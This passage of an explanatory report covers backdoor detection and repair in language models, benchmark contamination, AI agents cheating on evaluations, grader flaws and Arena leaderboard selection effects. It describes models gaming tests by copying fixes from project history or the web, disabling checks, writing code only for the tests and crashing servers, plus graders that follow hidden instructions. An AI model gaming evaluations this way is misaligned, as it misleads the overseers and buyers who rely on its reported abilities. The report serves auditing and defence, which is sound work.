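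Triggers are harder to recover when they are meanings instead of fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts sampled freely from the model was related to the backdoor, so a scanner that relies on memorised examples would find little to use. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when they already knew the harmful action, and succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the company's scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends using it alongside other defences.

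The broadest competitive tests come from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. NIST helped to run rounds in which teams' scanners had to sort unseen models into backdoored and clean. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a scanner scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists results for trigger inversion and related methods. The best AUCs were 0.91 to 0.93 in the first four image rounds, up to 0.95 for text classifiers, 0.71 for models that detect malicious network traffic, and 1.00 for language models.

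Yet the same report calls large language models a "security crisis" and says they make traditional detection methods obsolete. The perfect score is less impressive because the backdoored models in that round used fixed sentences as triggers and responses. In the image rounds, scanners that did well in one round often did poorly on models from another, though some teams' later entries were more general. Reese and colleagues also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that models develop without an attacker, for example by associating cows with grass. A scanner can therefore correctly flag a weakness in a model that nobody tampered with.

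In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

In their first construction, the backdoor activates only when the input carries a valid digital signature, which takes a secret key to produce. Someone who can only query the model has practically no chance of finding such an input. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of internet security. Someone who can inspect the weights might still notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

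Their second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer tampers with the random numbers used to build the network. The proof covers simple networks with a random first layer, which are very different from language models. One version assumes that continuous learning with errors is hard, which roughly means distinguishing pure noise from noise with a faint repeating pattern in a secret direction. Another assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables, a problem known as sparse principal component analysis.

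The proofs and the scanner results are consistent because they concern different attacks. The scanners caught backdoors that researchers had planted with ordinary poisoned examples, while the proofs require an attacker who controls training, such as a supplier. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against poisoning by web authors or labellers, who lack that control, than against a backdoor planted by a dishonest supplier.

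### Repairing or replacing the model

Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that repair could be practical even when perfect detection isn't. In principle, a company could repair every model it buys without first finding a backdoor.

Further training on clean data usually takes the fewest resources, but backdoors survived it in several of the experiments described earlier. In an experiment described by Reese and colleagues, training against attacks sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points to a specialised method that trains a model while disturbing its internal signals. This method removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger, but it gives no general guarantee.

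Targeted removal is meant to erase the backdoor and keep everything else the model has learned. One TrojAI team trained models on randomly labelled data until this erased both their normal task and the backdoor, then retrained them on the task with a few correct examples. This takes far fewer resources than training a new model. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that another method cut attack success rates from 95–99% to below 1% for several kinds of trigger, while the models still predicted text well.

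Repair can also damage a model that was never poisoned. In a TrojAI test on street-sign classifiers, simple pruning, which removes some of a network's connections, left the attack success rate at 24% and clean models with only 51% accuracy on ordinary pictures. The best method tested reduced attack success to 7% and kept clean models at 98% accuracy. But it had learned from 288 similar classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and a company that buys one model has no such collection.

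The company would also struggle to confirm that a repair had worked. Researchers test repairs with triggers they planted themselves, but the company wouldn't know which triggers to test. Testing a known trigger isn't enough either, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off a backdoor. A repaired model might stop responding to the original trigger but still respond to another. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to output its own trigger. The company could test any trigger the model output, but a model that output none could still be poisoned.

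Retraining without the poisoned data gives the best evidence that the poisoning has been undone, because it removes the cause. If the company doesn't know which data was poisoned, the new model may learn the same behaviour again. The amount of retraining needed depends on whether the poison entered during fine-tuning or pretraining. If each submission is about 1,000 tokens long, repeating the fine-tuning on 5,000 submissions means processing 5 million tokens. Repeating the pretraining of a model like Souly and colleagues' largest means processing 260 billion tokens, which is 52,000 times as many.

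If only a recent month's reports are suspect, the company can go back to the last model it trusts and retrain without those reports, provided it has kept that model and the data. It can't retrain the supplier's model this way without the supplier's help. If it suspects a backdoor in that model, replacing the model is safer than trying to repair it.

### Does the defender benefit from moving second?

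Anthropic argues that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must choose the poisoned items before the defender inspects the data and the model. Someone who planted poisoned comments on web pages in 2024 couldn't have tested them against a scanner published in 2026, but a developer who kept the data and the model can apply every new method to both.

The regression experiments partly support this. BayesClean, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed after studying stealthy attacks, beat most older defences when there was a lot of poison. But the simulated attacker got past the older defences without knowing which one the defender would use. Those defences all expected poisoned examples to stand out, so the same disguise worked against most of them.

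The attacker and defender also act in a different order elsewhere in the pipeline. A dishonest supplier can run every published scanner on a model and sell it only if it passes. A user who sends false reports can see how the April model behaves and change tactics for May. If the supplier has planted a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues described, inspecting the model later won't reveal it.

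The argument is most convincing for pretraining text, but there the defender has to find perhaps 250 documents among billions. Anthropic says that defences need to work at scale against a constant number of poisoned items. The voting method guarantees this kind of protection but is too expensive for a large language model, and the scanners that defenders can afford don't guarantee that a model is clean.

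## Checking whether a benchmark score was earned

A model with no backdoor may still be worse than its benchmark scores suggest. The supplier's model ranked first on every benchmark the company looked at. But a score can be too high because the model had seen the answers, the grader (the program, model or person that scores each answer) accepted wrong answers, or the developer published only its best results.

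An inflated score doesn't prove anyone cheated. A developer may train on test questions deliberately, or a web crawl may collect them without anyone noticing. A model may also find a loophole that nobody asked it to look for. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* argues that an unintended solution spoils a measurement whatever the model understood or meant. The company can likewise judge a score without considering intent, though it would care about intent when deciding whether to buy from the supplier again.

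### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data or in anything it can look up during the test. Developers usually search training data for it with overlap checks. The simplest check splits each test question into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and removes any training document that contains one of them. If n is small, the check also removes harmless documents that share a stock phrase with a question, and if n is large, it can miss copies in which a few words have been changed.

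MinHash, a faster method for very large collections, estimates how similar two documents are overall. If A and B are their sets of n-grams, the similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that appear in either. The program turns every n-gram into a number with a hash function and keeps the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals J, so repeating this with a few hundred hash functions gives a good estimate. MinHash can miss a question inside a long page, though. If a page has 5,000 different n-grams and 50 of them make up the whole question, J is only 1%.

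Both methods compare wording, so they can miss a reworded question. "A shop sells pens in boxes of 12. How many pens are in 7 boxes?" has no two-word run in common with "Seven cartons each hold a dozen pens. What is the total?", but a model that has learned the answer to one has an advantage on the other. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. The model scored about as well as GPT-4, then the leading model, and n-gram checks did not detect the reworded questions.

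A buyer without the supplier's training data can't run overlap checks but can test the model on newly written questions. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match an older benchmark in style and difficulty. Accuracy was up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, but hardly fell at all in the leading models.

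Matching the difficulty is harder in programming. The 2025 paper on SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark that keeps adding recent software bugs, reports that one agent fixed about 19% of them, compared with 43% on an older benchmark of the same type. Contamination may explain some of that gap, but the newer bugs also came from many more projects and may have been harder to fix.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

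The older benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. It passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests, most of them written by the people who fixed the original bug. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after software engineers had screened out tasks with unfair tests, and developers soon quoted scores on it whenever they released a model.

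In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement word for word. This shows that the models had been trained on those tasks, probably because developers train on public code. The test doesn't measure how much this raised their scores, and a model that can't reproduce a fix may still have benefited from training on it.

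OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that reject correct work because they require a detail the bug report never mentioned, such as a particular function name, or check for extra features. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's audit as finding tests that incorrect solutions could pass, which is the opposite of the main problem OpenAI reported.

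The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were chosen because o3 struggled with them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. That is still more than the 5–10% error rate given in *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the benchmark by the independent research group Epoch AI.

Unfair tests lower the scores of models that haven't seen the solutions, but they also make contamination easier to spot. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the bug report didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning roughly identified the later software version that introduced it. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the model's score, although it may have guessed some of the missing details rather than remembered them.

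OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent that can run commands may be able to find a fix it hasn't memorised. Software projects keep a history of every change, and for a time the copies of projects supplied with SWE-bench included changes made after the bug report. An agent could search this history for the fix and copy it.

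This happened with IQuest-Coder-V1, an open model for programming. Its developer announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified and published the transcripts of the model's runs. Outsiders noticed in the transcripts that the model had copied answers from the project history. According to Wang and colleagues, roughly a quarter of its correct answers came from there. A review titled *IQuest-Coder-V1* attributes this to outdated test files and reports that the developer reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%. The model's public description, *IQuest-Coder-V1-40B-Instruct*, and its technical report now give the lower figure. None of these accounts suggests that the developer told the model to copy.

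*IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison table in which the best rival scored 80.9%. IQuest-Coder's original score of 81.4% would have put it first, but its corrected score of 76.2% put it behind four commercial models and level with a fifth. The team had used n-gram matching and MinHash to keep test questions out of the training data, but neither could have prevented the inflated score, because the model found the answers during the test.

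The model originally passed 407 of 500 tasks, and the correction removed 26 of those passes. If about 100 of the 407 were copies, the model must have been able to solve most of those 100 tasks without copying. Deleting all the suspect passes would have given a score of about 61%, which is too low.

Other evaluators have compared scores with and without access to the answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests in which Cursor, which makes a coding tool, removed the project history and blocked nearly all internet access. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports the effect of removing only the later history.

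| Model | Benchmark | Score with access | Score without | Fall in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 | Jain |
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest setting | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 | Jain |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-Bench Pro | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 | *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* |
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest setting | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 | Jain |
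| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 | Jain |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting listed | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 | Jain |
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest setting | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 | Jain |

On the multilingual test, Composer 2.5 scored almost 3 points higher than Opus 4.6 with access and more than 4 points lower without it, so a buyer comparing the two would have picked a different model depending on the conditions.

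The effect depends on both the model and the test set-up. Jain found that Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro, even with the internet also blocked, while the other study found that it lost 6.9 points. Jain notes that the gap varies with the prompt, and that telling a model to keep working led to more attempts to find the answer. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, an instruction to inspect the project history raised two Qwen models' scores by 17 and 21 points when the history contained the fix.

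Models sometimes start looking for an existing solution because the test suggests that there is one. In one case Jain describes, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the test machine had a newer version of the program in which the bug was already fixed. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

### Cheating in the US government's evaluation logs

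In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old evaluation transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results, distinguish two kinds of cheating: solution contamination, in which a model gets information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task. An AI tool flagged suspicious transcripts, and people confirmed every case in which cheating had led to a pass.

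| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking puzzles with a secret string to find | Found published solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off a check or wrote code only for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version), attacks on known software flaws | Crashed the server by overloading it instead of using the flaw | 4.8% |

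These figures are lower bounds, because the tool may have missed cases. They are also averages over several models, which can hide a larger effect on one of them. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* shows that all the grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from one of the five models, o4-mini, on 5 of 498 tasks. This raised o4-mini's score by one percentage point. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string, and none succeeded.

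A later audit found far more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three different prompts, with one attempt for each combination, and reviewers checked all 1,518 transcripts. Under the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Passes obtained by cheating therefore made up 15.4% of attempts and 37.1% of passes. Kouremetis compares the 37.1% with CAISI's 0.3%, but CAISI's figure is a share of all attempts, so the matching figure is 15.4%, which is about 50 times as high. The later audit also used newer models, different tasks and different reviewing methods, so the comparison can't show how much cheating has increased.

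Telling the models not to cheat helped only partly. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and some of the activity moved from web searches to probing the test system. Cutting off access is more reliable, though it only stops attempts from succeeding and doesn't stop models from trying. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes two recent projects that do this for coding tasks by removing leftover project history, hidden tests and other clues from the test environment.

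### Graders that accept wrong work

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published two audits of benchmarks for AI agents. In one, an AI agent examined the scoring software of 13 benchmarks and found 45 confirmed flaws, each with a working demonstration. The other used an agent built to exploit such flaws. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that this agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh, GAIA, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

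The paper by Wang and colleagues followed in May. It covers ten benchmarks and counts 219 flaws, many of which would not raise a score by themselves. Their tool scored at least 90% on every benchmark except AgentBench. That includes OSWorld, so an attacker could score higher there than the 73% from April.

They sort the flaws into eight classes. In some benchmarks, the agent can access the answers. WebArena, which tests whether an agent can use websites, kept its reference answers in a file the agent could open. In others, the agent works in the same environment as the grader, or even the same running program, and can change the data the grader uses. The scoring software for SWE-bench Verified, for instance, took its results from a test program that a submission could alter.

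Other graders check the wrong thing. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, asked for a component written in a particular programming language. The grader confirmed that the component existed, but then tested a different piece of code. The remaining classes of flaw include overly loose answer matching, unnecessary permissions for the agent, and language-model graders that can follow instructions hidden in an answer.

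The audits show what was possible, but they are not evidence that any developer obtained a published score this way. Wang and colleagues used only information and actions available to a model during a normal test, so a real model could have used their exploits. But a model that used the SWE-bench exploit throughout would have scored close to 100%, and the best published score in February 2026 was 80.9%. CAISI did see models try to rewrite the tests on that benchmark, but those attempts failed because the scoring software restores the test files before grading. The Berkeley exploit altered something the software does not restore.

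Fixing one flaw often left others. Wang and colleagues had a second AI agent repair each benchmark, which stopped nearly all of the original exploits. But when they ran their tool again, it found new ones, and only four of the repaired benchmarks had fewer than half as many vulnerable tasks as before. Three rounds of attack and repair cut the share of vulnerable tasks to below 10% in all four, and to zero in WebArena and OSWorld, though the tool may have missed some exploits. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable because their basic design lets a submission interfere with its own grading.

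*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a redesign that addresses several of these problems. Experts audited every task, the agent can connect only to the model that runs it, and a separate clean environment grades the finished work.

A benchmark score can overstate what a model can do even when the model didn't cheat. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR paid maintainers of the original projects to review fixes by five AI models, mixed with fixes written by people. The maintainers would have rejected many of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. These models had not cheated, but the tests checked less than a maintainer would.

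### Choosing what to report

A developer can also inflate a score by repeating a fair test and reporting only the best result. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Developers have even more room to select favorable results when they can choose which benchmarks to report, and they can be similarly selective on rankings built on public votes.

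A model's settings can affect its score even more. In Jain's results for the multilingual test, Opus 4.8 scored 79.5% at its lowest effort setting and 91.2% at its highest. A chart that compares one model at its highest setting with another at its lowest could therefore show a gap of more than 11 points even if the two models were identical.

Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, looks at several models released in the same week of September 2026. The published scores put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 at agentic coding and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie doubts that ranking because the developers disclosed so little about their prompts, tools and numbers of attempts. Without those details, a buyer can't tell whether two scores are comparable, though their absence doesn't prove selective reporting.

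### Auditing one claimed score

Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8, for example, examined the claim that the model solved 87.1% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Before testing such a claim, an auditor needs to know the model's exact version and effort setting, the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts per task and what the agent could reach on the network.

The next step is to read the transcripts. Cursor gave all 731 transcripts to an AI auditor that saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the agent had passed, so the result couldn't influence its judgement. In 57% of the runs, the agent had found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost exactly. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the project history. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the answer. People should check a sample of such verdicts, including runs that the AI auditor cleared, because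 CAISI's experience suggests that these tools miss cases.

If the auditor counts every retrieved answer as a failure, the score falls to 0.871 × 0.37, or about 32%. As with IQuest-Coder, this is too low, because a model that copied a fix might have solved the task without it. A better check is to rerun the test in a sealed environment, where the model scored 73.0%. Assuming it again solved the tasks it had solved without retrieving the answer, it could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks on which it had retrieved one.

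The environment must not be so restrictive that honest work fails. Cursor, for example, still let agents download standard software packages. An auditor can also add a few tasks that no honest solution can pass, so that any pass reveals cheating. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built such impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated on most of them.

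The 73.0% may still include fixes that the model memorised in training, so the auditor needs new tasks from code that was never public. If the model solves 60 of 100 new tasks, its score has fallen by 13 points. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the true fall could be anywhere from 3 to 23 points. The new tasks may also be harder. Running several other models on both sets helps, because harder tasks should lower every model's score, while a much larger fall in one model suggests that it had seen the old tasks. This comparison would not work if every model had seen them.

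| Version of the score | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| As claimed | 87.1% | Includes answers the model looked up |
| Suspect passes counted as failures | About 32% | Denies credit for tasks the model could have solved |
| Rerun in a sealed environment | 73.0% | May include memorised answers |
| New private tasks (invented example) | 60%, give or take 10 | Few tasks, perhaps of different difficulty |

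A report should give all of these figures, because each addresses a different objection. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should come with such an audit trail, including the results of leakage checks, any requirements the tests assume but don't state, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks.

The publishing company can get new tasks more easily by using next month's submissions. These did not exist when the supplier trained its model, so the model can't have memorised them. Two editors can label 1,000 of them without seeing either model's output, and the company can compare both models against those labels. The company would learn more about spam screening from this comparison than from first place on a public benchmark.

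## Reading a ranking built on public votes

The supplier's model also ranked first on a public leaderboard, where visitors vote on answers and nobody marks them right or wrong. The best-known such leaderboard is Arena, which began in May 2023 as a university project called Chatbot Arena and was later known as LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so contamination is less of a problem than with a fixed set of questions.

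A high ranking can be worth a lot of money. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. Arena has a commercial interest too. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

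### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is the formula that reward models apply to labellers' choices, with a strength for each competitor in place of a score for each answer. A program fits the strengths to the recorded votes, then multiplies each one by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. In terms of the published ratings R, the chance that a voter prefers model i to model j is

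P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in 64 of 100 contests, and prefer B to C in 64 of another 100. The formula puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. It also predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two.

Differences near the top are much smaller than that. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on Arena's rankings for the first week of September 2026, listed the top model at 1507 and the second at 1505. With a gap of two points, the chance that a voter prefers the leader is

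1 / (1 + 10^(−2/400)) ≈ 50.3%

The model in twentieth place had 1482 points. Even against that one, the leader would win only about 53.6% of votes.

These predictions depend on several assumptions. A chain of contests must link every model to every other, and however the models are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. The kind of prompt must stay roughly the same, because a model that beats another at mathematics may lose to it in Russian. The votes must also be an unbiased sample of each model's performance, which they aren't if someone can discard disappointing results.

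In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena was violating all three. They combined records of 2 million contests and studied 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. English prompts fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in contests, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. They also ran a simulation with four models and two types of task, in which the mix of tasks changed halfway through. Removing one model at that point produced a different final order from keeping all four. The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but it used invented win rates, so it doesn't measure how much Arena's own ranking was distorted.

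### How certain a place is

A rating is an estimate, and its standard error, the typical size of its random error, shrinks as the model gets more votes. For a model that meets evenly matched opponents, Singh and colleagues put the standard error at about 347/√n points after n votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

Arena publishes a margin with each rating. In September 2026, the leader had 1507 ± 5 from 27,189 votes and the runner-up had 1505 ± 4 from 72,099. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4 points, so a two-point lead doesn't establish which model voters prefer. A lead can exceed the margin on the difference even when the two ratings' margins overlap. If the runner-up had scored 1499 ± 4, the margins would still have overlapped, but the lead would have been 8 points, which is more than 6.4.

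Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each model's place. A model's best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose whole margin lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose margin reaches above the bottom of its own. The September leader's spread would have run from first to at least third, because the models in second and third place both had ratings above 1502, the bottom of the leader's margin.

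### Publishing the best of several variants

Before releasing a model, a developer can enter versions of it on Arena under false names, see how each one scores, and release whichever it likes. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues sampled 5,864 contests and found 27 such variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. They also found 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because they rely on the models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong.

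As with repeated runs of a benchmark, publishing only the best result raises the expected score, even if all the variants are identical. Suppose a developer enters ten copies of a model whose true rating is 1400, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will average about 1415. With 27 copies, it will average about 1420.

| Identical copies tested | Average gain with a standard error of 10 (about 1,200 votes each) | Average gain with a standard error of 6.3 (3,000 votes each) |
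|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 22 | 14 |

A gain of 20 points raises a model's predicted share of votes against an equal opponent from 50% to only 53%. But in the September 2026 ranking, the same gain would have moved the twelfth-place model, which scored 1489, above the leader.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the AI company Cohere. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say its experience there prompted the study.

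### Why the estimates of the gain disagree

Singh and colleagues also simulated a developer whose variants differ in quality. They report in their summary of findings and main text that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, but an appendix describes the same chart as showing a gain of 50 points from 20 variants.

The two figures can't come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can't produce a smaller average gain. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants therefore requires ratings with a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from 20 requires about 27. The written descriptions don't give the standard deviation. The researchers probably changed it between drafts and didn't update one of the passages, though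 they don't say so.

In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argued that the chosen spread determined this simulation's entire result, and that the simulation mixed up real differences between variants with luck in the votes. Arena calculated from its real data that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone are fairly close. A formula in Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 points for the same case, but it is an approximation that is too high when there are few variants, and the exact average is about 14. The larger gains in their simulation come mostly from real differences between variants.

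In an example from the same appendix, the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. If a developer tests 27 such variants with 3,000 votes each, the best score will be about 42 points above the average variant's true rating. About 38 of those points come from the top-scoring variant being better at winning votes, and only about 4 come from luck.

Arena considers the 38 points legitimate because, in its view, one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. This is mostly right for a buyer, because the better variant is the one on sale. But the ranking can mislead anyone who uses it to compare developers. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival by choosing the best of several models, while the rival entered only one.

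A model that wins more votes on Arena also may not be better at anything else. A developer that enters more variants receives more of the visitors' prompts, which it can learn from. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data and compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. The model won 23.5% of comparisons when none of its training data came from Arena and 49.9% when 70% did. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

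LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that a language model judged those comparisons, so they don't show what would happen with human voters. The objection is fair, although Singh and colleagues chose the test because its rankings had closely matched Arena's.

### Arena's reply and its later rules

Arena also disputed the experiment with identical copies. Singh and colleagues had left out the margins of error, which were ±27 for the copy at 1069 and about ±20 for the other, which Arena put at 1054. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. This refutes any suggestion that Arena treated the two copies differently, but not the argument about selection, which depends on chance differences of this kind.

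Arena answered the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that in 2025 it had tested nine for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It denied having an "unstated policy", because it had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024. The policy from LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site then, mentions preview testing. But in the same reply Arena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made this clear.

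Another dispute was mainly about definitions. Arena said open models accounted for 40.9% of the activity on the leaderboard, not the 8.8% reported by Singh and colleagues. The lower figure covered only fully open-source models. When Singh and colleagues added models with public weights but more restrictive licences, their total was 38.6%.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the May policy in LMArena (2025), a new model's score was provisional only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel before release. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, the score of any model tested anonymously is preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after release. The table compares the 2026 policy with the five changes that Singh and colleagues called urgent.

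| Change requested | Arena's policy in April 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score, with no withdrawals | Developers receive the scores of unreleased variants privately and may withdraw them | No |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test multiple variants, within the system's capacity | No |
| Retire open and proprietary models in equal proportion | Arena may retire models for several reasons, with no rule on proportions | No |
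| Choose contests so as to reduce uncertainty | Mostly equal chances, with more contests for new and leading models, and a correction in the ratings | Partly |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list | Yes |

The preliminary label is a good safeguard against scores inflated by luck. Suppose a variant scored 15 points too high on its first 1,200 votes. If Arena keeps those votes and adds 2,000 new ones, the excess falls to about 6 points, and after 25,000 new votes it is below 1. A buyer who waits until the label disappears and the margin is small has little reason to worry about lucky variants. But the policy no longer says how many new votes are enough, while the 2025 version specified 2,000.

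The label does not correct for some developers having more variants to choose from than others, and outsiders cannot tell how many variants were tested before a score was published. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy that also covers agents, keeps the same rules on private testing. In 2025 Arena promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, but in its 2026 policy it says only that it releases a fraction of its data, so outsiders may also have less to check.

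### The Llama 4 model that people couldn't download

On 5 April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 and advertised a second-place Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, one of the new models. In the announcement, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the Maverick it released for download.

Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was optimised for chat. Arena responded publicly that Meta had not interpreted Arena's policy the way it expected developers to, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers. It later tested the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd.

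More votes could not have corrected this error, since they would only have made the wrong model's score more precise. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of the 27 variants, so it is unknown whether Meta picked the experimental version because it had scored best among them.

The 2026 policy addresses this problem more directly than it addresses selection. A developer that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can test the public version. The rule works only if someone notices a difference, which is easier when the weights are public than when the model runs on the developer's computers.

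### Rigged votes

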